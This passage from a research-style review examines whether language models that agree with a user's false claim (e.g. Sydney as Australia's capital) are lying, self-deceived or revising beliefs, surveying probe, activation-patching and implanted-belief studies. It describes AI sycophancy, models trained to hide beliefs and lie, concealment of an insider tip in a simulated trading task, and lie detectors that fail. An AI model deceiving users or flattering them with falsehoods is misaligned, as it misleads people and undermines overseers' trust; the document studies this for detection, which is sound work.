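This standard creates a problem for anyone looking for two conflicting beliefs. Mele suggests that people who prefer degrees of belief can read "believes" as "gives more than a 50% chance". Australia has only one capital, so no coherent set of probabilities gives both Canberra and Sydney more than 50%. A representation that did would be less belief-like by this standard. The researcher could allow one local conflict in an otherwise coherent system, or look for two separate representations that are each coherent.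 Either way, if she follows the standards, she looks for one view of the world first. Using a probe that meets the standards therefore doesn't presuppose two beliefs, and may even make two beliefs harder to find.

Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects. Without it, a probe trained on facts about animals reveals little about what a model believes about capitals. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against strong uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction that separates true statements from false ones can differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities. A model might still keep track of the truth using different directions for different kinds of statements, but researchers would find that representation much harder to read.

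The final standard, use, corresponds to the fourth step of the inference. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain, and a researcher shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation to choose. Marks and Tegmark ran a real test of this kind. They altered the activations that seemed to encode truth and checked whether models still classified statements correctly.

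It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation when the model may be lying. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help an honest model to tell the truth and a deceptive one to deceive. So if a researcher weakens the representation of Canberra and the model still says "Sydney", she can't conclude that the model wasn't using the representation, because a lying model would have said "Sydney" anyway. She would have to look for effects on the model's other behavior in the same conversation, since a representation that guides neutral answers may have no effect once the user has spoken.

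Jacqueline Harding proposed a related condition, that internal representations in general must be capable of being wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein think this adds nothing to their own list, because anything that represents truth could give a statement the wrong value. But it suggests a useful check on a probe. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that beliefs differ from other representations because truth is their standard of correctness, so a false belief is defective. A probe that seems to read beliefs should therefore score as true any falsehoods the model sincerely believes. If it always matched the facts, even when the model was plainly mistaken, it would be measuring something other than the model's beliefs.

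### A working definition for detecting falsehoods

Researchers who build detectors need a rule they can apply to thousands of transcripts, and the standards are too demanding for that. Hollinsworth and colleagues credit a model with a belief if any one of three conditions holds: the context contains clear evidence for it, the model gives the true answer once the pressure is gone, or its training required it to learn the fact. Their definition of a "knowing falsehood" even includes a true statement that the model wrongly believes to be false.

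The definition requires the model to believe that its statement is false, but allows it to believe that the statement is true as well. A self-deceiver with both beliefs would therefore count as stating a knowing falsehood, just as a liar would. That is reasonable for a detector, since the user hears something false either way, but such a detector doesn't distinguish self-deception from lying.

The criteria can also count sincere mistakes. Mele's Sid has clear evidence that Roz doesn't love him, but on Mele's account he believes that she does. If he were a language model with that evidence in his context, he would meet the first criterion for believing that she doesn't. The third criterion has a similar effect in the Canberra case. Any competent model will have learned Australia's capital in training, so it would count as believing "Canberra" in every conversation, even one where the user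 had changed its mind. These shortcuts let the researchers label a large dataset with little effort, but the labels can't show that a model kept its belief while agreeing with someone.

### When a probe and an answer disagree

By 2023 several researchers had found that probes identified true statements slightly better than models' own answers did, and some had compared the difference to lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), Liu, Casper and colleagues examined what the disagreements between probes and answers consist of. They tested two models that are now old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions, using a linear probe on the last layer.

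In one example, the question is whether the musician Sting is a police officer. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, which makes "yes" about 78% likely if we ignore every other continuation. The probe gives "yes" only a 10% chance of being correct. Liu and colleagues sorted all such pairs by whether the probability of the right answer was below a third, in the middle, or above two thirds:

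| | Model confidently wrong | Model unsure | Model confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe confidently right** | "deception" | heterogeneity | agreement |
| **Probe unsure** | confabulation by the model | agreement | heterogeneity |
| **Probe confidently wrong** | agreement | confabulation by the probe | probe error |

Confabulation means the model gives a confident wrong answer when the probe finds no clear signal either way, so there is no sign of a hidden true belief. Heterogeneity means the model and the probe do well on different questions. The top left cell, which includes the Sting example, is the only one where the model seems to know one thing and say another.

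Confident contradictions between the model and its probe appeared in significant numbers only on CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, where the probe also made many confident errors of its own. They were rare on the other two sets, BoolQ and SciQ. Most of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their probabilities matched how often they were right. Averaging the probe's and the model's probabilities, with weights chosen on separate examples, beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. On SciQ, GPT-J scored 84.1% by itself, its probe 88.6% and the two together 90.5%. The model's output therefore contained information that the probe lacked, so the probe wasn't simply reading a better answer that the model had but didn't give.

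The comparison was also uneven because the probes had learned from many labelled examples and the models had been given none. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on the same kind of questions, its answers were 6.9% more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, although the probe was still 1.7% more accurate on BoolQ. The training may have taught the model new facts or only how to use information it already contained. Either way, the gap can be explained without assuming that the model intended to conceal anything.

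Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks and say that such disagreement is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. Calling it necessary assumes that the probe works, because a model could lie about something on which the probe is unsure or wrong. Their questions also didn't involve a user who wanted a particular answer. If a model and a probe both chose Canberra when the question was neutral, but confidently disagreed once the user mentioned Sydney, the case would fall in the top left cell, and ignorance would be a much less plausible explanation.

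### Beliefs that researchers implant

To find out whether a probe detects what a model believes or what is true, researchers need cases where the two differ. They can create such cases by training a model to believe something false, as Stewart Slocum and colleagues did in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They tested how deeply models believed the implanted claims by checking whether a claim affected answers to questions several logical steps away, whether the model still believed it after scrutinising it or being challenged, and whether the model represented it similarly to genuine knowledge, as measured by linear probes.

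When a model was trained on many generated documents consistent with a fact, the implanted fact often passed these tests. Stating the fact in the prompt or directly editing the model's internal mechanisms did not implant it deeply. Even after training on documents, claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were often fragile, and the models represented them differently from genuine knowledge.

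The results give some support to the third step of the inference, since a probe can respond to an implanted falsehood much as it does to the truth. They also suggest that a user's remark about Sydney, which is only text in the prompt, would produce a shallow belief at most. But a shallow belief may be enough for one conversation, and the two-belief account doesn't require the false belief to be as deep as the true one.

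*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors by training 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. The study verified these beliefs in the models' chains of thought and checked that they carried over to tasks outside the training. These checks come closer to the standard of use than a neutral question does, because the model visibly reasons with the belief.

Cooney compared four detectors: a second model that reads the chain of thought, a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's replies, and two activation probes. On lies elicited by a prompt, all four did better with more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. On the 13 trained models, the probes and the probability classifier did much worse. Only the detector that reads the chain of thought remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Balanced accuracy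 is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest statements, so guessing gives 0.5. The verification partly explains this success, because it favoured models whose beliefs were legible in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported that probes trained on their larger and more varied dataset were highly effective in the setting where Cooney's had failed. The activations had evidently contained a usable signal that the earlier probes missed, so a disappointing probe result is weak evidence that a model has no hidden belief. Researchers built these models to say the opposite of what they believe, so a successful result shows that a probe can detect lying. It doesn't establish what the same probe would show in a model that sincerely believed its false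 answer and still believed the truth.

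## Whether the true answer survives inside the model

A model that agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia still stores the right answer in its parameters, since it will name Canberra in the next neutral conversation. It is harder to tell whether the right answer is also active while the model agrees. Some researchers conclude that the model detects the user's mistake and agrees anyway, and others that the user's answer replaces the right one before the model responds. If the model is lying or holds two conflicting beliefs, the right answer has to survive in some form. If it has changed its mind, we would expect little trace of Canberra outside the parameters.

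### The idea of an override

The idea that models compute the true answer and then discard it came partly from research on misleading examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models several solved examples, with either correct or incorrect answers, and extracted each layer's prediction for a new case. The early layers behaved much the same in both conditions. The predictions diverged sharply at a "critical layer", after which accuracy kept falling in models given incorrect examples. The researchers traced part of this fall to some late attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier tokens. These heads copied false answers from the examples, and disabling them reduced the effect.

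These models were more accurate partway through their computation than at the end, as one would expect if later steps overrode the true answer. But a series of wrong answers in the prompt also suggests that the user wants another wrong answer, so a model may copy them without holding a false belief.

Wang and colleagues similarly describe the effect of a user's opinion as an override of learned knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's wrong option became dominant at about layer 19. Yet they also write that the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer" when the prompt contains an opinion. If so, at the position they measured, the opinion seems to have kept the right answer from taking the lead rather than overriding an answer already established. Their curves are averages, though, and could hide questions on which the right answer led for a few layers.

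They also swapped activations between neutral and opinionated runs. Putting the neutral activation into the opinionated run cut Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement in the neutral run to 47%. However, they made the swap at layer 32, the model's last layer, where the activation already contains the answer. The swap therefore replaces one answer with the other and can't show what happened to the correct answer.

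Presenting the user as a beginner or an expert changed each model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4%, and Llama's last-layer activations were nearly the same for the different levels of expertise. Changing "they believe" to "I believe" in the prompt had a larger effect, raising agreement by 13.6% on average. These results don't look like a careful weighing of evidence, although the newer models that Shapira and colleagues tested did follow credible sources more often.

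### Heads that respond to false claims

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asks whether a model that agrees that Australia's capital is Sydney fails to detect the error or detects it and agrees anyway. Pandey concludes that the model detects the error.

The main experiments examine attention heads at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. In half of the prompts, a user gives a wrong answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the other half, the user gives the right answer. Pandey scores each head by how much its average output differs between the two:

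$$\text{importance}=\lVert W_O(\bar v_{\text{wrong}}-\bar v_{\text{right}})\rVert$$

Here $\bar v_{\text{wrong}}$ and $\bar v_{\text{right}}$ are the averages, $W_O$ converts them into what the head adds to the residual stream, and the bars denote the size of the result. Pandey then ranks the heads again, using prompts that ask the model to judge statements true or false without giving anyone's opinion.

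The two rankings largely agree. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, they share 13 of their top 15, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, they share 40 to 87% of their top heads.

Pandey calls the true-or-false task "factual lying", but it doesn't require the model to lie. When Pandey explicitly told models to lie, six of the seven tested had fewer top heads in common with the sycophancy ranking, and Gemma-2-2B had only 6 of 15 in common. Pandey uses "lying" only for a signal that separates true from false assertions, and makes no claim about intent.

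Setting the output of the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised the model's agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed (69% to 70%). When Pandey removed the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones in the larger Gemma-2-27B, agreement rose from 10.5% to 100%. The signal helps keep these models from agreeing with users' mistakes.

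It also seems to persist after training against sycophancy. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same initial training but different post-training. The older version agreed with wrong opinions 39% of the time and the newer one 3.5%, yet the overlap between the rankings only fell from 57 of 72 heads to 51. If the new post-training taught the model few new trivia facts, ignorance can't explain most of the older version's agreement.

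### Agreement and resistance averaged together

To show that a model registers an error and agrees anyway, one has to find the error signal on the occasions when the model agrees. Pandey's main measurements average over all prompts with a wrong opinion. Since Gemma-2-2B agreed with about 28% of them, the average is roughly

$$\bar v_{\text{wrong}}=0.28\,\bar v_{\text{agreed}}+0.72\,\bar v_{\text{resisted}}$$

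If the signal had a strength of 1 whenever the model resisted and 0 whenever it agreed, the average would still be 0.72, and the heads would still rank near the top.

The silencing experiment has the same limitation. It turned about 53 in every 100 responses from resistance into agreement, which shows that the signal was present and effective when the model resisted, but not that it was present in the 28 cases where the model already agreed. In some of those cases, the model may simply not have known the answer. A model that scores 69% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, doesn't know many of the answers.

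In one analysis, Pandey applies the logit lens to three models and separates trials where the model resisted from trials where it agreed. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference between the two groups' average scores peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 and fell to 8.9 by the end. Pandey takes such a peak as a sign that the model computes the right answer and later overrides it.

But we can't work out either average from the difference between them. Suppose a positive score means that the model leans towards correcting the user. A gap of 20 could come from averages of 25 and 5, in which case the model leaned towards the truth even when it went on to agree, or from averages of 10 and −10, in which case it didn't. If the score does work this way, an override should also make the two kinds of trial look alike in the middle layers and separate near the end, but the gap was largest before the end.

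Qwen3 8B provides better evidence, because it agreed with every wrong opinion in the test set. Pandey trained a probe on this model to tell wrong opinions from right ones, and the probe then separated false statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.85. If the model also agreed with every wrong opinion in the probe's training prompts, the probe must have found a signal in trials where the model agreed.

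However, Qwen3 8B also scored 50% on the true-or-false questions, no better than guessing. It may have given the same answer to every question. If so, its activations contained a truth signal that guided neither its agreement nor its neutral judgements, which falls short of a belief in the working sense. Silencing the shared heads also had the opposite effect in this model, reducing agreement by 61 percentage points, so the same kind of head can support resistance in one model and agreement in another.

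The signal may also partly reflect the word the model is about to say. A model that resists usually answers "no" to a wrong opinion and "yes" to a right one. When Pandey translated the shared direction into vocabulary, one end favoured words such as "neither" and "none" in Gemma, and the other favoured "yep" and "agreed". Pandey describes this as an axis from rejection to endorsement. Qwen3 8B is evidence that this doesn't explain the whole signal, because it gave the same reply to right and wrong opinions when it agreed with both.

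### A jury that argues for the wrong answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, come close to the opposite conclusion. They study how a model responds to wrong answers from several other models, as it might receive in a system of cooperating AI agents. They mainly test Llama 3.1 8B, using 400 humanities questions selected because the model gave the right option a probability above 80% when asked neutrally.

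One question asks for the only thing that Kant considers good without qualification. The model correctly chooses "a good will". The researchers then add the opinions of three other models, which all argue for "right action", and the model switches to that answer. Every prompt ends with "The correct answer is (", so that the next token will be a letter.

Kumarappan and Mujoo trained a probe for each layer on neutral runs, to predict the letter of the correct option from the activation just before the model writes its own letter. They then applied the same probes to runs with the jury. At the last layer, accuracy fell to 18.8% when the user quoted three named models, and to 0.8% when the same arguments were presented as a tool's output. If pressure had only weakened the information about the correct option, accuracy should have fallen towards 25%, the chance level with four options. Instead,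 the activations pointed towards the wrong answer, which Kumarappan and Mujoo call substitution.

Activation patching showed where the change happens. With the named jury, the probability of the right answer dropped by 0.764. Restoring the neutral activation at layers 10 to 12 had no clear effect, because later layers could still access the jury's opinions. Restoring it at layer 14 recovered 0.289 of the lost probability, and restoring it at layer 18 or later recovered nearly all of it. So the jury's influence reaches the answer position mainly between layers 14 and 18. Attention carries it there, while the other main component of each layer, which processes each position separately, had no measurable effect. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern.

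### A belief or the next letter

These results show that the wrong answer dominates the last position, but it is much less clear that they show what the model believes. In the neutral runs used for training, the correct letter was almost always the letter the model was about to write, so the probes had no way to learn to tell the two apart. The last layer's activation at that position also determines the next token, so a lying model about to write "A" would produce the same reading as a model that had come to believe A.

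If the probe mostly reads the coming letter, its accuracy should fall as the model yields more often. The paper's results follow this pattern closely:

| Source of the wrong answer | Yield | Probe accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments from three models, delivered by a tool | 98.0% | 0.8% |
| The same arguments, placed among the model's own earlier replies | 97.8% | 1.5% |
| The same arguments, quoted by the user with the models' names | 75.8% | 18.8% |
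| An insistent user alone | 44.0% | 35.5% |
| Three anonymous arguments, with no statement that they agree | 35.8% | 63.0% |
| Weaker versions of those anonymous arguments | 10.3% | 88.5% |

Across all twelve main conditions, the correlation between yield and probe accuracy is about −0.97. In eight of them, the two add up to between 97 and 101%. The probe was right about as often as the model didn't yield, so its accuracy adds little information beyond the yield.

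Kumarappan and Mujoo introduce "yield" as the rate at which the model flips from a correct answer to an incorrect one. But an appendix defines it by whether the activation at layer 25 lies closer to the typical activation for the wrong letter or the right one, so even yield isn't a direct record of the model's answers. The table therefore compares two ways of decoding similar information from the same position. The measure is also somewhat fragile. When the researchers removed the words "The correct answer is (" and recalibrated it on 400 questions, the yield for a unanimous jury of four fell from 80% to 68%. With 2,000 calibration questions it fell to 49%, while the yield with no wrong opinions rose from 8% to 39%.

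The row for the insistent user is closest to the Canberra case, although this user is much ruder and says that anyone who prefers the right answer is "unmistakenly, wrong". The probe's accuracy stayed above chance in this row, which could mean that traces of the right answer survived on every question, or that the model kept the right answer on some questions and lost it on others.

Two further experiments seem to support replacement. Kumarappan and Mujoo used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into many separate features, to find which features changed most under pressure. When they reset the top 100 to their neutral values at layer 19, the probability of the jury's answer fell by 21.9 percentage points, but that of the right answer rose by only 3.5. In the other experiment, they subtracted the average effect of pressure at layer 25, which lowered the probability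 of the jury's answer by 32.5 points and raised that of the right answer by 10.5. In both experiments, most of the freed probability went to the other wrong options.

If the right answer had still been present in the model, we might have expected it to gain more. But both interventions came after layer 18, when the jury had already affected the answer position, so they could have removed the wrong answer without making the model retrieve the right one again.

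### How an opinion redirects the answer

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) avoids Pandey's problem with averages by keeping only questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally but then gave in to the user on. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2-9B on science questions, using mild user remarks such as "I believe the answer is (B)".

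The researchers added a control to separate the effect of an opinion from the effect of answering with a different letter. In one version of each question, they left out the opinion and swapped the labels of the right option and a wrong one. If the right answer, helium, was option D and hydrogen was option B, helium became B. The model's answer changed from D to B in this version too, but only because it was still choosing helium.

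In Llama, patching neutral activations into the run with an opinion began to restore the original answer at around layer 12, while patching them into the relabelled run had almost no effect before layer 17. The user's opinion therefore reaches the answer position several layers before the model retrieves an answer. The logit lens misses this early stage because it detects only information in a form that is ready for output.

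Chen and colleagues identify two groups of attention heads. Early "opinion heads" carry the option the user prefers, and later "retrieval heads" fetch an answer from the options in the prompt. The retrieval heads strongly encode the right answer when the question is neutral and the user's answer when the model answers sycophantically. Disabling a small set of opinion heads in Llama removed most of the sycophantic answers and left its accuracy on neutral questions almost unchanged. The opinion signal was spread over more heads in the other two models.

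This plausibly explains why the right answer can seem both lost and intact. An opinion might lead the model to retrieve "Sydney" while information about Canberra remains at other positions or in the parameters. Disabling the opinion heads can restore the right answer, but that doesn't prove the model represented it while agreeing with the opinion. Removing the opinion's influence is much like asking the question neutrally, so the model may have retrieved Canberra only then.

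The findings also complicate Pandey's. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including Pandey's, rarely distinguished heads that carry an opinion from heads that output an answer. Pandey's example of a shared head is in layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, which is past the midpoint, as are the retrieval heads in Llama. Some of Pandey's heads may therefore carry the answer the model is about to give. This remains unsettled because the studies used different models and tasks.

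When the user only asks "Are you sure?", without suggesting another answer, the opinion heads have nothing to pass on. Chen and colleagues found that a different set of heads then suppresses the model's original answer and promotes a new one. So what happens to the right answer may depend on how the user objects.

### Models without post-training

Many researchers blame sycophancy on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training. To test this, Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models, which have only been trained to predict text, with post-trained versions from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. They used three kinds of jury, and questions that both versions of a model answered confidently.

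In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the base model yielded at least as often as the post-trained one. When the jury's arguments appeared among the model's own earlier replies, Qwen 2.5 7B yielded 92% of the time before post-training and 38% after. With a named jury, both versions yielded 4.8% of the time. Post-training therefore doesn't seem to have created the weakness, and sometimes greatly reduced it.

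That counts against explaining these cases by a trained desire to please, since a base model has not been rewarded for satisfying users. It also gives us less reason to call the false answer a lie. If a document shows three models agreeing on option A and then continues "The correct answer is (", "A" is a sensible prediction of the next token, even if it is the wrong answer to the question about Kant.

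However, all three conditions in this comparison used a jury rather than a single mistaken user, so the results don't rule out that post-training makes models more agreeable in ordinary conversations. Pandey also found some overlap in a base model between the heads for wrong opinions and those for false statements, so the two papers agree at least that part of the mechanism exists before post-training.

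### Directions that reverse during a conversation

If a probe trained in neutral conditions starts to label truths as false, the meaning of its direction may have changed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and recorded the model's activation as it read "Yes" or "No". This showed how the model represented answers it might never have given on its own.

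They summarise how well a probe separates the answers with a margin:

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\big]$$

For each question $q_i$, $a_i^{+}$ is the correct answer, $a_i^{-}$ is the incorrect one, and $\phi$ is the probe's score. If "Yes" scores 2 and "No" scores −1 for "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", the question adds 3 to the total. If the two scores are swapped, it subtracts 3.

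In their simplest test, the researchers told the model it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of each real answer. After a few examples, the margin became negative even for basic science questions. The direction had probably tracked the appropriate answer, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day conversations, to find a direction that marked the truth in both.

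The new direction also reversed, but only for some subjects. In one conversation, the model's character talked about the power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about chakras but roughly unchanged for general facts. The model's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to 0% on chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect on questions about its consciousness.

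Replaying a script from another model was enough to produce the effect, so the model didn't have to write the conversation itself. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect, even when they contained similar claims.

### A changed belief or a changed code

General facts stayed stable, which is some evidence that Gemma came to believe in chakras. If the conversation had only reversed how the model represents truth, general facts should have reversed too, as they did for the simpler probe on opposite day.

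But the direction might instead encode what the current character would assert. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the representation flipped back and forth as Gemma played each side. The working sense of belief requires a state that guides behaviour across situations, and one that reverses with each change of speaker doesn't do that. Adding a turn in which the model criticised its claims about chakras also moved the representation back towards the truth, but not far enough to make the margin positive again. Lampinen and colleagues think that role-play explains their results better than a change of belief does.

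In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues show that a truth direction can arise in a one-layer toy model because true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. Separating the two helps the model predict what comes next. If larger models learn truth directions in a similar way, the directions might partly reflect what kind of text the model is reading.

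Lampinen and colleagues also found direct evidence that a code can change. They identified a different direction, at the token before the answer, that pushed the model towards "yes" when nothing came before the question. The same push moved the model towards "no" after the chakras conversation, but the effect didn't reverse after the conversation about consciousness. Researchers therefore can't tell from neutral conditions alone whether a direction will keep its meaning in a particular conversation.

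The main probes also read the activation after the answer has appeared, so they can't show what caused the answer. A reversal at the word "Yes" might reflect a belief that the answer is true, or a judgement that it suits the conversation. In the Canberra case, a reversed reading for "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would be good evidence that the user had changed something in the model, but weak evidence that the model had come to believe the sentence.

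### How far the results conflict

The studies disagree less than they seem to about which layers the shift occurs in. Wang and colleagues call it late and Kumarappan and Mujoo say theirs occurs earlier, but both studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and their ranges overlap, at layers 16 to 19 and 14 to 18 respectively. In the same model, Chen and colleagues found the opinion arriving from about layer 12 and the answer from layer 17. The remaining differences may come partly from the methods, since patching can detect an influence at earlier layers than the logit lens can.

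Where the activation is measured matters more. Kumarappan and Mujoo read it where the model is about to write a letter, so it is bound to reflect mainly the chosen letter. Pandey's prompts include the question "Am I correct?", so the model has to judge a claim instead of choosing among four options. The model could recognize that "Sydney" is wrong without retrieving "Canberra". None of these experiments rules out the possibility that a truth signal remains at the word "Canberra" in the list of options after it has disappeared from the answer position.

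The kinds of pressure differ too. A jury offers arguments and an apparent consensus, while the user in the Canberra case offers only an opinion. When Kumarappan and Mujoo replaced one member of the named jury with a model that argued for the right answer, the yield fell from 75.8% to 5.3%. A long conversation can also give the model a character to play, which a single remark about Sydney hardly does.

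Increasing model size could strengthen or weaken these patterns. Pandey's mid-layer peak was clear in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters but absent in Llama 3.1 70B, where the difference between the trials grew until the last layer. Lampinen and colleagues found strong reversals in Gemma 3 at 27 billion parameters, somewhat weaker ones at 12 billion, and little change at 4 billion. Most of the detailed work on where the answer changes used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so its findings may not apply to the much larger models that people use most.

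The evidence for the lying account shows that agreeable models often retain the knowledge they would need to correct the user, and that some have an internal signal that helps them do so. It doesn't yet show that they usually register the error when they agree. Qwen3 8B is the closest example, but a weak one because its neutral judgements are poor. The two-belief account also requires the true belief to keep guiding something else in the same conversation, which none of these researchers tested.

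The base models are hard to explain as cases of motivated belief, since they give in to juries without any training to please. The ordinary-revision account explains the jury results better, especially the large effect of a single dissenter. It has more trouble explaining why, when the jury's arguments were deliberately feeble, the yield was 30.3% if the user quoted them but 99.8% if a tool delivered them. A model that weighs evidence well shouldn't accept feeble arguments because they came from a tool, even though trusting tools may be sensible in general.

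The reversals most strongly support the view that models lack settled beliefs, but only on subjects that a conversation has made part of the role. Gemma's answers about general facts stayed 95% accurate after it had played a god. Its answer about Australia's capital would probably not have changed either, unless the conversation had been about Australia.

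## Experiments that would tell the accounts apart

All five accounts predict that a model will sometimes agree that Australia's capital is Sydney, so more examples of agreement won't distinguish them. Researchers have to change something else and see what the model does.

| Test | Lying | Two beliefs | Motivated belief | Ordinary revision | No settled belief | Accounts that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
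| No audience from the start | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney | Varies | Lying, two beliefs, motivated belief |
| Audience leaves after the model agrees | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Varies | Two beliefs, motivated belief, revision |
| More reliable source makes the claim | Little change | Little change | More agreement | More agreement | Little change | Motivated belief and revision; the other three |
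| Mistakes cost more | Less agreement | Unclear | Less agreement | Same answer, more checking | Little change | Lying and motivated belief |
| Truth signal while the model agrees | Favours Canberra | Favours Canberra | Favours Sydney, perhaps weakly | Favours Sydney | Weak or unstable | Lying and two beliefs; motivated belief and revision |
| Strengthen the signal for Canberra | Still says Sydney | Unclear | Less agreement | Less agreement | Unstable | Motivated belief and revision |
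| Weaken the signal for Canberra | Still says Sydney | May stop saying Sydney | More agreement | More agreement | Unstable | Motivated belief and revision |
| Later task with no one to please | Acts on Canberra | Acts on each city in different tasks | Acts on Sydney, perhaps after checking | Acts on Sydney | No pattern | Motivated belief and revision |

### Audience, source and stakes

A model that lies to please a user has no reason to keep lying once the user is gone. On both accounts of self-deception, the model's answer depends on when the user leaves, because the wish to please has to be present while the false belief forms, but the belief can outlast the wish. A model that took the remark as evidence should say "Sydney" no matter when the user leaves.

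Shapira and colleagues fixed the audience in advance and found that the audience made almost no difference, which favours the revision account. But a trained habit of agreeing would also persist without an audience. Removing the user after the model has agreed would be a new test, because only the lying account clearly predicts that the model would go back to answering "Canberra".

A source's reliability should strongly affect the answers of a model that weighs evidence, and somewhat affect those of a model that weighs it with a bias. It should have little effect on a model that flatters the user, unless the user would be more annoyed to see a textbook contradicted than a less reliable source. The fairest comparison is therefore between a reliable source that the user doesn't care about and a weak claim that the user does care about.

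A third condition should name Sydney without endorsing it, because merely mentioning an answer can affect what the model says. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated what users do in a follow-up message from any answer they supply. Models rarely corrected a mistake when the user asked again or agreed with them, but often did when the user supplied the right answer, with or without the words "you are wrong". A plausible wrong answer led them away from the truth in the same way.

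Raising the stakes separates the accounts less well. If people test hypotheses to avoid the errors with the worst consequences, as the motivated-belief account suggests, a model should need more evidence before accepting Sydney as the answer when a mistake would be more serious. But a lying model that cares about the consequences would also have more reason to tell the truth. If the model has simply revised its answer, the stakes affect how much checking is worthwhile but not which city is more likely to be correct.

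Shkolnikov came close to running this test with the simulated trading system. Telling the models to maximise returns made them favour concealing the insider tip, even when concealment would forfeit the gains. With positively worded questions, the instruction increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 percentage points when concealment paid and by 3 when it didn't. However, the models scored below the required standard on checks of whether they had registered the payoffs, so we can't tell from this difference whether the payoffs mattered. Researchers who raise the stakes should first show that the model can correctly make a simple choice that depends on them.

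### The truth signal when the model gives in

If the truth signal still favours Canberra while the model is agreeing with the user that Australia's capital is Sydney, the model may be lying or may hold two beliefs. If the signal favours Sydney, the model has probably changed its mind, with or without a motive. Averages that include the occasions when the model resisted can't distinguish these possibilities.

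*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looks only at the failures of one model, Minerva-7B, which answered 29 of 125 misleading prompts falsely. In 25 of those 29 cases, a word for the true answer was readable in the model's intermediate layers. Most of the errors came from questions that presupposed the falsehood, such as "Why did Australia choose Sydney as its capital?" The model made 18 errors on these questions and 3 on prompts that stated the falsehood as a premise, though both sets covered the same 25 facts. The truth was evidently still available, but a readable word may have no effect on what the model does.

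In Tran's experiment, when Qwen 2.5 7B switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one, the probability it gave to its current answer being true fell by 0.85 on average. The model seems not to believe what it has just said. But rating an answer is a new task, so the rating may not reflect the state that produced the answer.

A probe gave a more ambiguous result. Tran trained it to predict whether the model's first answers were correct and then left it unchanged. Its score fell when the model gave in, as a truth signal should, but rose when the model repeated a wrong answer. So the probe may have tracked how settled an answer was, and a low score for "Sydney" might mean only that the answer was new. This pattern didn't hold for four of the other models on questions outside the probe's training set. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that truth probes often fail when a model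 plays a character with false beliefs.

Strengthening or weakening the signal could show whether it affects the model's behaviour. A lying model already represents Canberra as the capital, so strengthening that representation shouldn't stop the lie, and weakening it should mainly disrupt the model's other behaviour. If the user's remark competes with the model's knowledge, as it does on the motivated and ordinary-revision accounts, a stronger signal should make the model harder to sway. In Davidson's strongest case, where the true belief sustains the false one, weakening the representation of Canberra as the capital should also weaken the belief that Sydney is.

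### Acting on the claim later

The best test of whether a model believes its answer is a task in which it has no one to please. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, followed Slocum and colleagues' work on implanted beliefs and used several such tests, which others could adapt. In one, the model has to fix computer code, and the right fix depends on the disputed fact. In another, it has to estimate a number that takes several steps of reasoning to derive from that fact. In a third, the model is asked whether it is sure, then told that authoritative sources disagree.

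Researchers gave the tasks to a version of Qwen3 8B that they had trained to accept whatever "facts" its prompt contained. Training on documents about thousands of invented facts raised its measured belief in new ones from 9% to 86% on simple questions. The model applied a false fact in unrelated tasks, made up authorities to support it and dismissed the truth as outdated. When challenged, it abandoned the false fact more easily than models trained on one falsehood at a time.

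The untrained model also often went along with a false fact, but nearly always named the prompt as its source. A model that books a flight to Sydney "since you say that's the capital" may be following the user's stipulation too. Researchers should count these cases separately.

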